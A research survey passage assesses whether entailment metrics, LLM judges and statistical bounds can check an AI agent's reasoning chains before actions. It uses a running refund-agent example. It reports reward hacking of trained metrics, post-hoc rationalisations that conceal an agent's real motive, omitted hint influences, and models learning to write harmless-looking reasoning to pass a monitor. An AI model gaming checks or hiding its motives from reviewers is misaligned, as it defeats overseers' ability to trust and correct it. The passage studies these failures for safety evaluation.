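Training on a metric can go much worse. In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) trained a chatbot on six metrics that rate reply quality, using three sets of conversations. The chatbot stopped responding sensibly and instead copied the other speaker's words, gave the same reply every time, or filled in a fixed template, depending on the metric and the conversations.

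In 15 of the 18 combinations, these replies scored higher on average than replies written by people. One metric gave human replies an average score of 0.002 but gave a single, mostly meaningless reply 0.813. Deriu and colleagues reported the highest-scoring of ten runs for each combination, so a typical run may have been less extreme. In *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog*, Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022) called robustness against such gaming under-researched.

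The two training studies differ in several ways, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. Roit and colleagues used a penalty for drift, while Deriu and colleagues used the metric's score as the whole reward. The NLI model also measures whether a source supports a text, whereas the dialogue metrics measure a less clearly defined quality.

Gupta and Joshi's more general explanation is that the outcome depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find and repeatedly exploit the checker's errors. In one experiment, a model trained with flipped rewards on 40% of the questions reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when no rewards were flipped. In another, the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained a particular word, and the model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 86% under a correct checker. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the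 model did not exploit it.

By this account, an empty sentence that reliably raises almost any score is more dangerous in training than a metric's mistake about the dates in one article. A metric's overall accuracy doesn't show which kind of error it makes. The evidence comes mostly from mathematics, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, so the evidence may not fully apply to entailment metrics.

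A drift penalty can help, and so can training the checker on the flaws that a model has found. In one study, this training prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judges. But when the researchers searched again, they found new words that let 9% to 31% of bad responses through. A checker's error rate can also change as the writing model improves. One checker that worked without reference answers missed 32% of wrong answers from a weak model and 83% from a stronger one. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring a checker's errors on the trained model's own outputs, both at the start and at the end of training.

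Checkers that score individual reasoning steps have the same weakness. In one study, researchers trained a model on such scores, and 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when they rephrased the model's responses.

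## Can the metrics tell a valid reasoning step from an invalid one?

A reasoning step is harder to check than a sentence in a summary because it is supposed to add something new, while a summary sentence usually restates something in its source.

In the refund agent's chain, checking "The policy allows this refund" requires both the 30-day rule and the number of days that have passed. "34 days have passed" is the result of a calculation, and it relies on a premise the agent never wrote down, that March has 31 days. If the agent had added 22 and 12 and gotten 24, the wrong step would differ from the right one by a single digit, and a model that relies on wording would have little basis for scoring them differently.

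A slip like that also affects later steps. From "24 days have passed", the agent could validly infer that the request is within the limit and that the policy allows the refund. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) calls this a propagated error, where a step follows from an earlier step that is wrong. The paper counts a step as sound only if it is grounded, valid and free of propagated errors.

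Benchmarks label such steps differently. Under Jacovi et al.'s annotation rules, the inference from "24 days" would get no label for logic, because it comes after an invalid step. If the agent had misread the delivery date instead, the same inference would count as correct, because annotators had to assume stated facts were true. You et al. would call it unsound in both cases. A checker's score therefore depends partly on which rule the benchmark follows.

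### Planted errors and real ones

Golovneva and colleagues tested ROSCOE in two ways. They took correct reasoning chains from existing datasets and had a program damage half of them, for instance by repeating a step or shuffling the numbers. They also had five experts mark the errors in chains that language models had written for five other datasets. They reported the results as Somers' D, which for a yes-or-no label is the AUC on a different scale:

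Somers' D = 2 × AUC − 1

On this scale, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. On the six datasets with planted errors, the best ROSCOE score ranged from 0.79 to 1.00. On the five with human labels, it ranged from 0.54 to 0.82, and no score that uses an NLI model exceeded 0.58.

Each of these figures is the highest for any type of error, which may not be a reasoning error. For example, the perfect 1.00 came from a dataset in which ROSCOE's repetition scores found every duplicated step. Prasad and colleagues, who built ReCEval, reported results by error type for one of the human-labelled datasets, a set of grade-school maths problems. The table gives Somers' D for the best score in each suite.

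| Error in the chain | ROSCOE | ReCEval |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated step | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Misstated fact | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Logic | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Common sense | 0.19 | 0.21 |

Both suites detected repetition almost perfectly but logic errors only slightly better than chance. ReCEval's score of 0.25 for logic errors corresponds to an AUC of about 0.63. On questions about short passages of text, its score was 0.16, or an AUC of 0.58. These figures somewhat overstate how well a gate would perform, because Prasad and colleagues picked the best variant of each suite for each type of error after seeing the labels, whereas a gate's variant must be chosen beforehand.

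ReCEval did much better on planted errors in science explanations, scoring 0.89 for invented content and 0.88 for negated statements, but only 0.39 for swaps. Its two checks were also tested separately on this material. For invented content, requiring the stated premises to entail the conclusion scored 0.71, while looking only for contradictions with earlier text scored 0.14. For negated statements, the two checks scored similarly (0.84 and 0.90). A contradiction check is therefore little help in catching steps that go beyond their premises, such as the refund agent's made-up exception.

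The entailment check's result for invented content rose from 0.71 to 0.89 when people, rather than a program, split the steps into premises and conclusions. Prasad and colleagues caution that their metrics may not suit inferences that rely heavily on unstated knowledge. They suggest using a calculator for arithmetic errors.

ROSCOE's thresholds don't carry over between datasets either. Golovneva and colleagues found that a threshold that separated intact from damaged chains in one dataset would flag nearly every chain in another, including the intact ones. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) tried ROSCOE on chatbot answers, found the scores noisy and very sensitive to writing style, and used LLM judges instead.

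### The same model on two tasks

REVEAL, a benchmark that Jacovi and colleagues released in 2024, allows a more direct comparison because it labels support and logic separately in the same chains. Three language models wrote its 1,002 chains, which contain 3,360 steps, in answer to 704 questions. Some questions require combining two facts from Wikipedia, and others ask for a rough estimate or whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

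Five annotators from a pool of 13 labelled each item. In one task, they marked whether each step was relevant, whether it stated a fact or drew an inference, and whether the inference followed. In another, they compared the factual steps with up to three Wikipedia paragraphs. Jacovi and colleagues separated the tasks because checking a fact requires reading one paragraph closely, while checking an inference requires thinking about the whole chain.

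The annotators often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.49 for factual steps and 0.46 for logical ones. In total, 18% of chains had at least one step on which no three annotators chose the same label. Jacovi and colleagues looked at the 52 logical steps behind these disagreements and found a calculation or unit conversion in 42% of them and an invalid earlier inference in 29%. Evidently, people also find calculations and propagated errors hard to judge. The 1,002 chains exclude the disputed ones, so the test leaves out the cases that people found hardest.

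One of the checkers was an 11-billion-parameter NLI model, similar to the one that performed best in *TRUE* but trained on a different mix of datasets. The others were language models from 2022 and 2023, prompted with up to eight worked examples. The first two columns of figures are macro-F1 scores out of 100.

| Checker | Does the evidence support the step? | Does the step follow? | Invalid steps caught | Valid steps stopped |
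|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model | 88.4 | 47.3 | 75% | 57% |
| PaLM-2-L | 85.9 | 77.6 | 70% | 12% |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | 85.1 | 68.6 | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 59.4 | 26% | 9% |
| Flan-UL2-20B | 65.2 | 59.4 | 31% | 13% |

The NLI model was the best of the five at checking support and the worst at checking logic. Its F1 scores for the separate classes imply that it was correct on about 91% of support checks and 49% of logic checks. On logic, it scored only three points higher than a checker that called every step valid would score if 80% of steps were valid. That checker's F1 would be 89 for valid steps and 0 for invalid ones, which averages to about 44.

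The last two columns are estimates calculated from the F1 scores for each class, assuming that 80% of the steps were valid. The paper lists that share with its results, but its counts elsewhere imply 85%. At 85%, the NLI model would have caught nearly every invalid step and stopped 60% of the valid ones. With either share, the model was too strict, stopping more than half of the valid steps, which would make it nearly unusable as a gate. GPT-3 made the opposite mistake and let most invalid steps through, even though its macro-F1 was 12 points higher.

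Jacovi and colleagues conclude that training on simple factual claims does not carry over to complex logical structures. That is probably the main reason for the NLI model's low score, but there may be others. The model outputs a value between 0 and 1, and a different threshold might have balanced its errors better. An AUC would have shown this, but the paper doesn't report one.

The NLI model may also have been at a disadvantage because its input left out the question. The chains typically end with a sentence like "So the answer is no", which follows only if the reader knows the question. Jacovi and colleagues describe the task as judging a step against the question and the earlier steps, but the prompt they print includes only the earlier steps as the premise. If the NLI model received the same input, it was right to find no entailment for some of the steps that annotators had marked correct.

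The result is still strong evidence against the common assumption that a model that checks facts well can also check inferences with just a change of premise. It is weaker evidence about entailment models in general, because it comes from one model that was not trained on reasoning chains.

Logic errors were also less common in these chains than unsupported steps. An invalid inference appeared in 18.5% of the chains, while about 77% had a step that the evidence did not fully support. A gate that checked only for support could therefore stop many faulty chains, but it would stop sound ones too. Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 unsupported steps by hand and found that 21 were true. In 13 of those, the retrieved paragraph was relevant, but a reader needed general knowledge or a further inference to get from it to the step.

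The language models judged whole chains better when they checked each step separately. PaLM-2-L had a macro-F1 of 61.9 when it gave one verdict on the entire chain, and 76.4 when it judged each step and a chain failed if any step did. For GPT-3, the scores were 35.6 and 71.9. But PaLM-2-L's better result still implies that it missed about 20% of the faulty chains and rejected about 14% of the sound ones. Because 80% of the chains were faulty, nearly half of those it passed contained an error.

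### Whether one skill brings another

Lee and Hockenmaier used published results from several benchmarks to examine whether a model that evaluates one property well also evaluates others well. They conclude from the REVEAL results that skill at checking groundedness transfers poorly to checking validity, and that ready-made NLI models, which ROSCOE and ReCEval rely on, may be unsuitable for judging validity.

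REVEAL has only five checkers to compare, and the correlation between the two macro-F1 columns in the table depends heavily on one of them, the NLI model. The correlation is 0.08 with the NLI model and 0.68 without it, although four points are too few to establish much. The results are compatible with the simpler explanation that language models that are good at one task tend to be good at the other, and that the NLI model is a specialist.

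Validity and coherence were much more closely correlated. Lee and Hockenmaier took these results from PRMBench, which contains maths solutions with nine types of error. Models that were good at detecting contradictions between steps were also good at detecting when a necessary premise was missing. Some of that correlation may reflect general ability, because a stronger model would do better at both.

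The relation between validity and utility was looser, with an R² of 0.69. The comparison mainly concerns process reward models, which are language models trained to score each step of a solution. Developers can train them on human judgements of validity, or more cheaply on how often a step leads to the right final answer. Among models built on the same base, those trained the second way were clearly worse at finding invalid steps. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a finding that helps explain why. As many as 51.8% of solutions that reached the right answer to olympiad-level problems contained invalid reasoning. Training only on examples that scored well for both validity and utility produced a better model than training on either kind of label alone.

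A shop building a gate from its agent's past results could easily collect thousands of reasoning chains labelled by whether the refund was correct. A checker trained on those labels might learn which steps usually precede a correct refund, and approve an invalid step that happened to lead to one.

### Pairs of sentences and all the premises together

ROSCOE's contradiction scores miss the refund agent's mistake because they compare only two sentences at a time. You et al. measured how much this limitation lowers scores on two benchmarks, PRMBench and DeltaBench, which has much longer chains. They replaced the original NLI models in ROSCOE and ReCEval with prompted language models, so the differences within a column of the table come mainly from what the language model was given as input. The figures are macro-F1 scores out of 100.

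| What the model judges | PRMBench, GPT-4o-mini | PRMBench, Qwen3-4B | DeltaBench, GPT-4o-mini | DeltaBench, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSCOE: pairs of steps | 48.9 | 44.6 | 57.1 | 52.2 |
| ROSCOE: a step and a source sentence | 57.0 | 49.5 | 45.3 | 45.7 |
| ReCEval: premises and conclusion within a step | 56.8 | 55.4 | 41.6 | 52.8 |
| ReCEval: a conclusion and one earlier statement | 46.5 | 43.3 | 48.3 | 50.5 |
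| A step and everything before it | 59.6 | 64.1 | 69.9 | 50.6 |
| LLM judge: all steps in one request | 64.3 | 67.5 | 38.1 | 49.4 |

With GPT-4o-mini, giving the model everything before the step worked better than any of the ROSCOE or ReCEval methods on both benchmarks, and by almost 13 points on DeltaBench. With Qwen3-4B, it helped on PRMBench but not on DeltaBench. You et al. found that this smaller model often labeled the next claim as entailed regardless of its content, so supplying all the premises helps only if the model can reason with them.

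The LLM judge was the best method in the table on PRMBench and among the worst on DeltaBench. A checker that gave every DeltaBench step the same verdict could score 41.6, as one of the ReCEval methods did with GPT-4o-mini. The judge scored lower. You et al. suggest that long chains confuse a judge that has to assess every step at once, and note that the judge sometimes returned the wrong number of scores.

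For all of these results, You and colleagues also chose each threshold using labelled steps from the same benchmark, an advantage that a new gate would lack.

A process reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained to judge steps in mathematical reasoning, scored 74.9 on PRMBench, a mathematics benchmark. That was higher than either judge, but the model's score fell to 59.4 on artificial logic puzzles.

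### Errors that later steps inherit

You et al. designed those puzzles, called ClaimTrees, to study propagated errors. Each puzzle gives a starting fact and a set of rules, such as "from AZ, derive DG". The chain applies one rule after another, but one step uses a rule that is not in the set. That step is invalid, and every later step is unsound even if it correctly applies a rule from the set.

In one example, a chain uses a nonexistent rule to get from AZ to SG, then a real rule to get from SG to C6. GPT-4o-mini, which judged each step against everything before it, scored the first step 0 and the second 1. SG was still in the premise for the second step, even though the model had just rejected the step that derived it. Over the whole set, this method had a macro-F1 of only 49.1.

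Judging each step against the original facts and rules alone raised the score to 61.9, because an earlier mistake could no longer serve as a premise. But the model then has to redo the whole derivation in one go. On the maths solutions in PRMBench, the same change lowered the score from 59.6 to 48.4. The method from You et al. instead lets a step serve as a premise only to the extent that it has itself passed the check.

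Even a gate that stops a chain at the first failed step needs this, because it can miss the first error and go on to check later steps. Suppose a gate misses 20% of faulty steps and a chain has three of them in a row. If the misses were independent, the gate would stop the chain more than 99% of the time. But if the second and third steps follow correctly from the first, a validity check should pass them, so the gate would stop the chain only 80% of the time. If the gate misses the error in "24 days have passed", the refund will go through unless a later check compares the conclusion with the delivery record again.

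### Judging a step without seeing the rest

A gate on a working agent has to judge each step before the agent produces the next one. In *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?*, Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested whether not seeing later steps puts a judge at a disadvantage. They took 100 solutions from each of two sets of maths problems, one at grade-school level and one harder. For each set, three mathematics education specialists labelled every step for relevance and coherence. Coherence here means that a step follows logically from the earlier ones, which is closer to what Lee and Hockenmaier call validity. The correctness labels came from the existing datasets.

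Seven language models then judged the steps in two ways, with the complete solution and with only the question and the steps so far. Do and colleagues call the second method causal stepwise evaluation (CaSE). The table gives macro-F1 scores for the strongest closed model and the smallest open one.

| Judge and label | Grade-school, whole solution | Grade-school, steps so far | Harder, whole solution | Harder, steps so far |
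|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, relevance | 73.3 | 73.7 | 70.4 | 71.1 |
| GPT-4o, coherence | 75.9 | 77.2 | 69.5 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4o, correctness | 74.5 | 78.8 | 79.8 | 82.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, relevance | 52.3 | 58.8 | 47.5 | 63.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, coherence | 49.8 | 61.1 | 47.1 | 62.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, correctness | 41.9 | 63.6 | 37.9 | 67.9 |

Hiding the later steps never lowered the score. It raised the score for correctness in 13 of the 14 combinations of judge and dataset, and for coherence in 11, though the coherence gains among the larger models were mostly small. Do and colleagues attribute the improvement to hindsight bias, in which knowing how a solution ends influences how the judge rates its earlier steps. Some of it may also come from judging one step at a time, which would fit the LLM judge's trouble with the long chains in DeltaBench.

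The coherence scores are less encouraging. GPT-4o agreed with the experts on 90% of the grade-school steps, but most steps were coherent, so high agreement was easy to reach. Its macro-F1 was 77 on the grade-school steps and 70 on the harder problems.

A coherent chain can also be wrong. Some of the grade-school solutions contained an incorrect step even though experts had marked every step as relevant and coherent. About 52% of these still reached the right final answer, compared with 24% of the solutions that had an incorrect step and also failed on relevance or coherence. Coherence is therefore a useful sign, but a gate that relied on it would have passed the 48% that ended in a wrong answer.

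The judges in these tests range from GPT-3 to GPT-4o and Qwen3, and all came out in 2025 or earlier. On REVEAL's logic task, PaLM-2-L scored 18 points higher than GPT-3, so a better model can do much better on the same steps, and the models of late 2026 may score higher than any tested here. A team that wanted to use a newer judge would have to measure the judge's missed-error rate on labelled chains from the team's own agent. If the team's annotators agreed no better than REVEAL's did, it would need several labels for every step.

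## Does a coherent explanation show how the model reached its answer?

Even a checker that judged every step correctly would assess only the text, and a model can write a sound argument for an answer it reached some other way. For example, the refund agent pays because the customer threatened a bad review. If the request had come on 2 April instead of 12 April, the agent could have written that 24 days had passed, that the policy allows refunds within 30 days, and that the refund was due. An agent that ignored the threat could have written the same words, so a metric would have to give both explanations the same score.

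Angdembay and colleagues show a flawless derivation of a hinted answer by Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Without the hint, the model incorrectly answered E to an algebra problem. Given the hint that the user thought the answer was B but wasn't sure, it derived B, the correct answer.

The example is less conclusive than it looks, because the model's answers varied between attempts. When the researchers repeated such problems without the hint, Llama solved 59% of them, so it may have derived B on a second attempt without relying on the hint. Angdembay and colleagues claim only that the answer changed when the hint was present. They present it as an inference that the model started from the answer.

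Looking at a model's internal activity can give more direct evidence. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers saw Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59 by combining a calculation with something like a lookup table for adding numbers near 36 and 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, which is a valid way to reach 95 but leaves out the lookup.

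### Rationalisations that contain errors

Some after-the-fact arguments do contain mistakes that a metric could find. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied five small models on questions with two possible answers. They could predict a model's final answer from its internal activity just before it began to reason, with an AUC above 0.9 on most tasks. They then altered that activity to push models from right answers to wrong ones and examined the resulting arguments.

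In some explanations, the model made up a fact, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and reasoned validly from it. In others, it stated true facts but drew a conclusion that didn't follow. A validity check would pass the first kind and could stop the second. Catching the first kind requires checking the facts against a source.

The conclusions of these arguments were false, so each argument had to contain a false premise or an invalid step. If the model has already settled on a correct answer, or the rules leave the decision open, its argument may have no such flaw.

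Agents can also settle on an action early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a model would call a tool, sometimes before it had written any reasoning. When they changed the decision by altering the model's internal activity, the written reasoning often justified the new decision.

### Entailment scores and human labels

Angdembay and colleagues tested whether step-by-step entailment can separate faithful chains from unfaithful ones. They used a version of the benchmark from *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) with about 1,300 chains that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The benchmark's chains come from four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) answering questions about logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biomedicine.

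An NLI model estimated whether the question and the earlier steps entailed each step. On the 633 chains for which every metric was available, all from the two open models, the mean entailment score had an AUC of 0.493, no better than chance. The number of unsupported steps did slightly better, at 0.569. Using only whether the answer was wrong gave 0.696. An LLM judge (GPT-4o-mini) reached 0.771 on these chains and 0.782 on the full set.

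A gate usually can't determine whether the answer is wrong, so that figure is only a point of comparison. It is high because wrong answers made up 39% of the labelled chains but 69% of the unfaithful ones (52% in an earlier version of the benchmark). A metric that only detected wrong answers would therefore seem to detect unfaithfulness. To remove this effect, Angdembay and colleagues analysed wrong and right answers separately. The table gives the AUCs for the 633 chains.

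| Signal | Wrong answers (270) | Right answers (363) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of unsupported steps | 0.541 | 0.626 |
| Number of steps of any kind | 0.547 | 0.622 |
| Effect of deleting steps | 0.470 | 0.333 |
| LLM judge | 0.635 | 0.832 |

On wrong answers, only the judge did detectably better than chance; none of the metrics did. The judge still did much worse on wrong answers than on right ones.

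On right answers, the NLI model's count of unsupported steps had modest success, but a count of all the steps (the row below) worked just as well. Longer chains have more unsupported steps, so the NLI count mostly measured length. When Angdembay and colleagues used the share of unsupported steps instead, the AUC on the full set was 0.507 for wrong answers and 0.528 for right ones.

The third row comes from a test designed to measure faithfulness. It deletes steps one at a time and measures how much the probability of the model's answer changes, on the theory that a faithful chain is one the answer depends on. When the answers were right, the test rated chains that defended a given answer as more faithful than chains that solved the problem. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has actually solved a problem can solve it again with a step missing, whereas a model defending a given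 answer depends more on the text.

### What the labels record

The test used a small NLI model trained on pairs of sentences. Such models can be unreliable at detecting whether a step follows, so some of the failure may come from errors in assessing validity rather than from the gap between validity and faithfulness. For wrong answers, the 95% interval for the count of unsupported steps is also wide, from 0.476 to 0.608, so a weak signal is still possible. The chains came mostly from small models, and none came from a recent frontier model.

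The labels are a bigger problem, because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly. Shen and colleagues had two annotators look for signs of unfaithfulness in the text. About 42% of the unfaithful chains got that label because they seemed to justify an answer chosen in advance, and another 58% because the argument broke down, most often by skipping a step. In one chain, the model correctly answered that the word "coma" never stood for anything. The annotators marked the chain unfaithful because they thought the model had reversed its earlier reasoning without explanation.

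The annotators' final agreement was high, with kappas from 0.81 to 0.97, but they had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't settle. Agreement about the text also doesn't show that the labels match what happened inside the model. A perfect rationalisation would probably have been labelled "faithful", so the benchmark provides little evidence about cases like the refund agent, which pays because of a threat but cites the dates as its reason.

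This makes the NLI model's result look worse, since an entailment check should find skipped steps and broken arguments. It also makes the judge's result less impressive, because the judge had the same text as the annotators and similar instructions, so it may have recognised the same visible signs without detecting anything about the model's actual reasoning. Even against these labels, an AUC of 0.782 is low for a gate. If the scores for faithful and unfaithful chains were normally distributed with equal variance, catching 80% of the unfaithful chains would mean blocking about 40% of the faithful ones.

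### How often models leave out an influence

Experiments with hints partly avoid the labelling problem, because the researchers control what influences the model. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted answer. An LLM judge found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 69.7% of those cases.

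The share of hints that models acknowledged ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, depending on the model. It also varied by type of hint, from 79.4% for hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key to only 35.5% for hints presented as an answer the model had given before.

These figures depend heavily on the method. The overall rate was 82.6% with a second classifier, instead of 69.7%. For DeepSeek-R1, Young found a rate of 74.8%, while a 2025 study reported 39%. Young's hints were more explicit, which may explain part of the difference.

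The text a gate checks also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion study, covers 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint only in the reasoning it wrote before its visible answer, and in 11.8% it didn't acknowledge the hint at all. A gate that checked only the visible answer would miss most of the acknowledgments.

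An agent gets much of its information from tools, and there the record may be thinner. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. They gave each model signs of a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or as the output of a tool. The wording was identical. They then measured

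unrecorded influence = F × (1 − R)

where F is the share of answers that follow the preference, and R is the share of those answers whose chain records a decision to follow it. If half the answers follow the preference and 30% of those say so, the unrecorded influence is 35%.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the preference came from a tool, with gaps in R ranging from 0.08 to 0.77. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. The researchers wrote the tool calls themselves, so the test doesn't cover how an agent behaves when it chooses what to look up.

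### Omission and unfaithfulness

Leaving out a hint doesn't prove that the rest of a model's reasoning is fake. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that many chains of thought that omit a hint are merely incomplete, because a short text can't report everything that affected the model. When they sampled 16 chains per question from one small model, the chance that at least one mentioned a hint attributed to a professor was nearly 90%. For subtler hints, extra samples made little difference in the small models.

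They also took chains that a model had written after seeing a hint and gave them back to it with the original question, without the hint. The effect of the chain is

P(hinted answer | question, hinted chain) − P(hinted answer | question, original chain)

This difference was often clearly above zero, even when the chain never mentioned the hint. In these cases, the hint had changed the written reasoning, which then changed the answer. But across 100 examples in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), suggesting an answer sharply reduced the number of reasoning steps that affected the outcome.

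This is a good reason to be careful with the word "unfaithful", but it doesn't help a gate much, because a gate checks one chain, not 16. If a customer's threat pushed the agent to look for arguments in favour of paying, those arguments may really have led to the payment, but the reader still wouldn't learn about the threat.

### When a sound argument is enough

Many gates can work without information about why the agent reached its decision. Barez and colleagues discuss a version of this view using a medical example. A model might reach a correct diagnosis by copying from similar cases in its training data, then explain it with textbook knowledge. A doctor can still use the explanation to check the diagnosis, but Barez and colleagues warn that such explanations can also hide systematic errors and lead to too much trust.

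The argument is strongest when the conclusion follows with certainty from facts that someone can check. If the delivery date, the request date and the 30-day rule are right, a customer who asks 24 days after delivery is owed a refund, whatever the agent was thinking. Adding the threat to the premises doesn't change that, because a deductively valid argument stays valid when premises are added. The gate needs only a reliable source, the complete rule and a correct check of the steps, because the agent's bad motive does no harm in this decision if its argument is sound.

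New information can weaken most arguments. "The customer has ordered from us for years, so the damage claim is probably honest" is reasonable until we learn that the customer has made the same claim six times. A chain of reasoning that omits those claims can be accurate in every sentence and still support the wrong decision. The gate therefore has to check what the agent left out, which it can't do by comparing each sentence with the record.

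### When the reader wants the motive

A different problem arises when the policy lets the agent make exceptions for loyal customers but doesn't require it to. Suppose two equally loyal customers ask for an exception, and only the first threatens a bad review. The agent approves the first request, citing loyalty, and refuses the second, citing the 30-day limit. Both arguments are sound, so a gate that checks them one at a time would pass both, and the shop would be rewarding threats without knowing it.

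The motive also matters when people read the chain to predict what the agent will do next. An agent that pays because of the dates should refuse once 30 days have passed, whereas one that pays because of threats might still pay. The motive matters too for a reviewer who wants to know whether an agent is biased or is working against its instructions. A chain can be useful to that reviewer if it reveals a bad motive, as Barez and colleagues point out, even if the chain is incomplete. But a chain that reveals no bad motive is only weak evidence that the agent doesn't have one.

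A validity gate can even make such disclosures rarer. If the agent writes "The customer threatened a bad review, so the refund is due", the gate should stop the step because the conclusion doesn't follow. If the agent tries again and cites the dates, the gate lets the same refund through, and the shop loses the only sign of the motive unless it kept the first draft. Training can strengthen this effect. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers rewarded a model partly for passing a check on its reasoning, and the model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still carrying out harmful strategies.

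Finding out why a model gave its answer takes evidence from outside its chain of thought. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained simple classifiers on models' internal activity to detect answers that hints had influenced. Classifiers that ran before the model wrote any reasoning did as well as an LLM that read the whole chain, and those that ran afterwards did better. This method requires access to the model's internals, which a company renting another company's model usually lacks.

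The shop could instead run the same request with and without the threat and compare the decisions. A model's answers vary between attempts, as Llama's did on the algebra problems, so the shop would have to run each version several times before attributing a difference to the threat.

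## Can a metric's score be turned into a statistical guarantee?

The shop may only want to know how many bad refunds will get past the gate, regardless of how the refund agent reached its decisions. A certificate would cap that number, for example at one faulty decision in 1,000. Several research teams have attached statistical guarantees to checkers of model output. The mathematics is sound, but the guarantees limit different quantities, and usually not the missed-error rate.

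### ARES and its random premises

The strongest case for certifying a reasoning chain comes from ARES (Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability), which You and colleagues designed to handle errors that later steps inherit. An entailment model estimates the probability that the given facts and rules entail the first step, and ARES keeps that step as a premise with the same probability. If it drops the step, later steps can't rely on it. ARES then scores the second step against the given facts and rules, plus the first step if it was kept, and continues this way through the chain. It repeats this process many times, and each step's final score is its average over the runs.

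Take the agent that added 22 and 12 and got 24. Suppose the entailment model gives "24 days have passed" a probability of 0.10, so the claim survives in a tenth of the runs. The next step is "The request is within the limit". The model gives it 0.95 when the false claim is among the premises and 0.05 when it isn't. (These probabilities are invented.) The average is

0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.14

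A check against all the earlier text would have given the same step 0.95.

An exact calculation would need every combination of kept and dropped claims, and each extra claim doubles their number. ARES therefore estimates the average from N random runs, where

N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

Here m is the number of steps, ε is the largest acceptable error in any step's score, and δ is the chance that at least one step's error exceeds ε. The formula follows from Hoeffding's inequality: the average of N independent values between 0 and 1 differs from its true value by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2Nε²). With m steps, the chance that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most m times this bound.

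For ten steps, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives ln(400)/0.02, or about 300 runs. Each run makes ten entailment calls, for about 3,000 in total. A chain of 100 steps would need only 415 runs, but reducing the error to 0.01 for ten steps would take almost 30,000. In practice, the program makes fewer calls because it reuses the model's answer when the same premises come up again. In the tests, ARES used between 3% and 31% of the samples that the formula requires.

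You et al. compared ARES with seven other methods that use the same language model, including ROSCOE and ReCEval. The table gives macro-F1 scores out of 100.

| Benchmark | ARES, GPT-4o-mini | Best other method | ARES, Qwen3-4B | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench (maths) | 64.0 | 64.3 | 63.6 | 67.5 |
| DeltaBench (long chains) | 70.8 | 69.9 | 49.8 | 57.9 |
| ClaimTrees (artificial logic) | 90.3 | 62.8 | 72.3 | 52.1 |
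| CaptainCookRecipes (cooking steps) | 63.3 | 58.9 | 51.7 | 60.1 |

With GPT-4o-mini, ARES averaged 72.1 over the four benchmarks. It did best on ClaimTrees, scoring at least 89 on chains of up to 50 steps, while the other methods fell to between 30 and 40. On PRMBench it was level with an LLM judge that read the whole chain once. You et al. explain that inherited errors are less common in naturally occurring chains and that annotators don't always mark them.

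### A precise estimate of the wrong number

The bound limits the error from using a few hundred runs instead of every combination. The entailment model defines the quantity being estimated, so the bound does not show how often that model is wrong.

Suppose the model had given "24 days have passed" a probability of 0.90. The next step would then score 0.86, and a gate with a threshold of 0.5 would let the refund through. Running ARES 30,000 times would only make the estimate of that score more precise.

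The bound implies little about accuracy. It applies everywhere, including to Qwen3-4B on DeltaBench, where ARES had a balanced accuracy of 51.3%, barely better than guessing. You et al. acknowledge that ARES can only improve on a model that already judges entailment correctly, and they warn that it may create false confidence.

### Calibrating against labelled answers

To limit real errors, a method needs examples that someone has checked for correctness. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) uses such examples to set a threshold for deleting claims from a model's answer. A language model splits the answer into claims, a scorer rates each one, and the system removes those below the threshold. The guarantee is that at least a chosen share of the shortened answers, say 90%, will contain no false claim.

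The team sets the threshold using labelled answers. For each answer, it finds the lowest safe threshold, meaning that no false claim survives at that threshold or any higher one. With 50 labelled answers and a target of 90%, it sorts the 50 safe thresholds and uses the 46th smallest. A new answer's safe threshold is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined order, so the 46th smallest is high enough with a probability of at least 46/51, or 90.2%. In general, the rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of labelled answers and α is the permitted share of bad ones.

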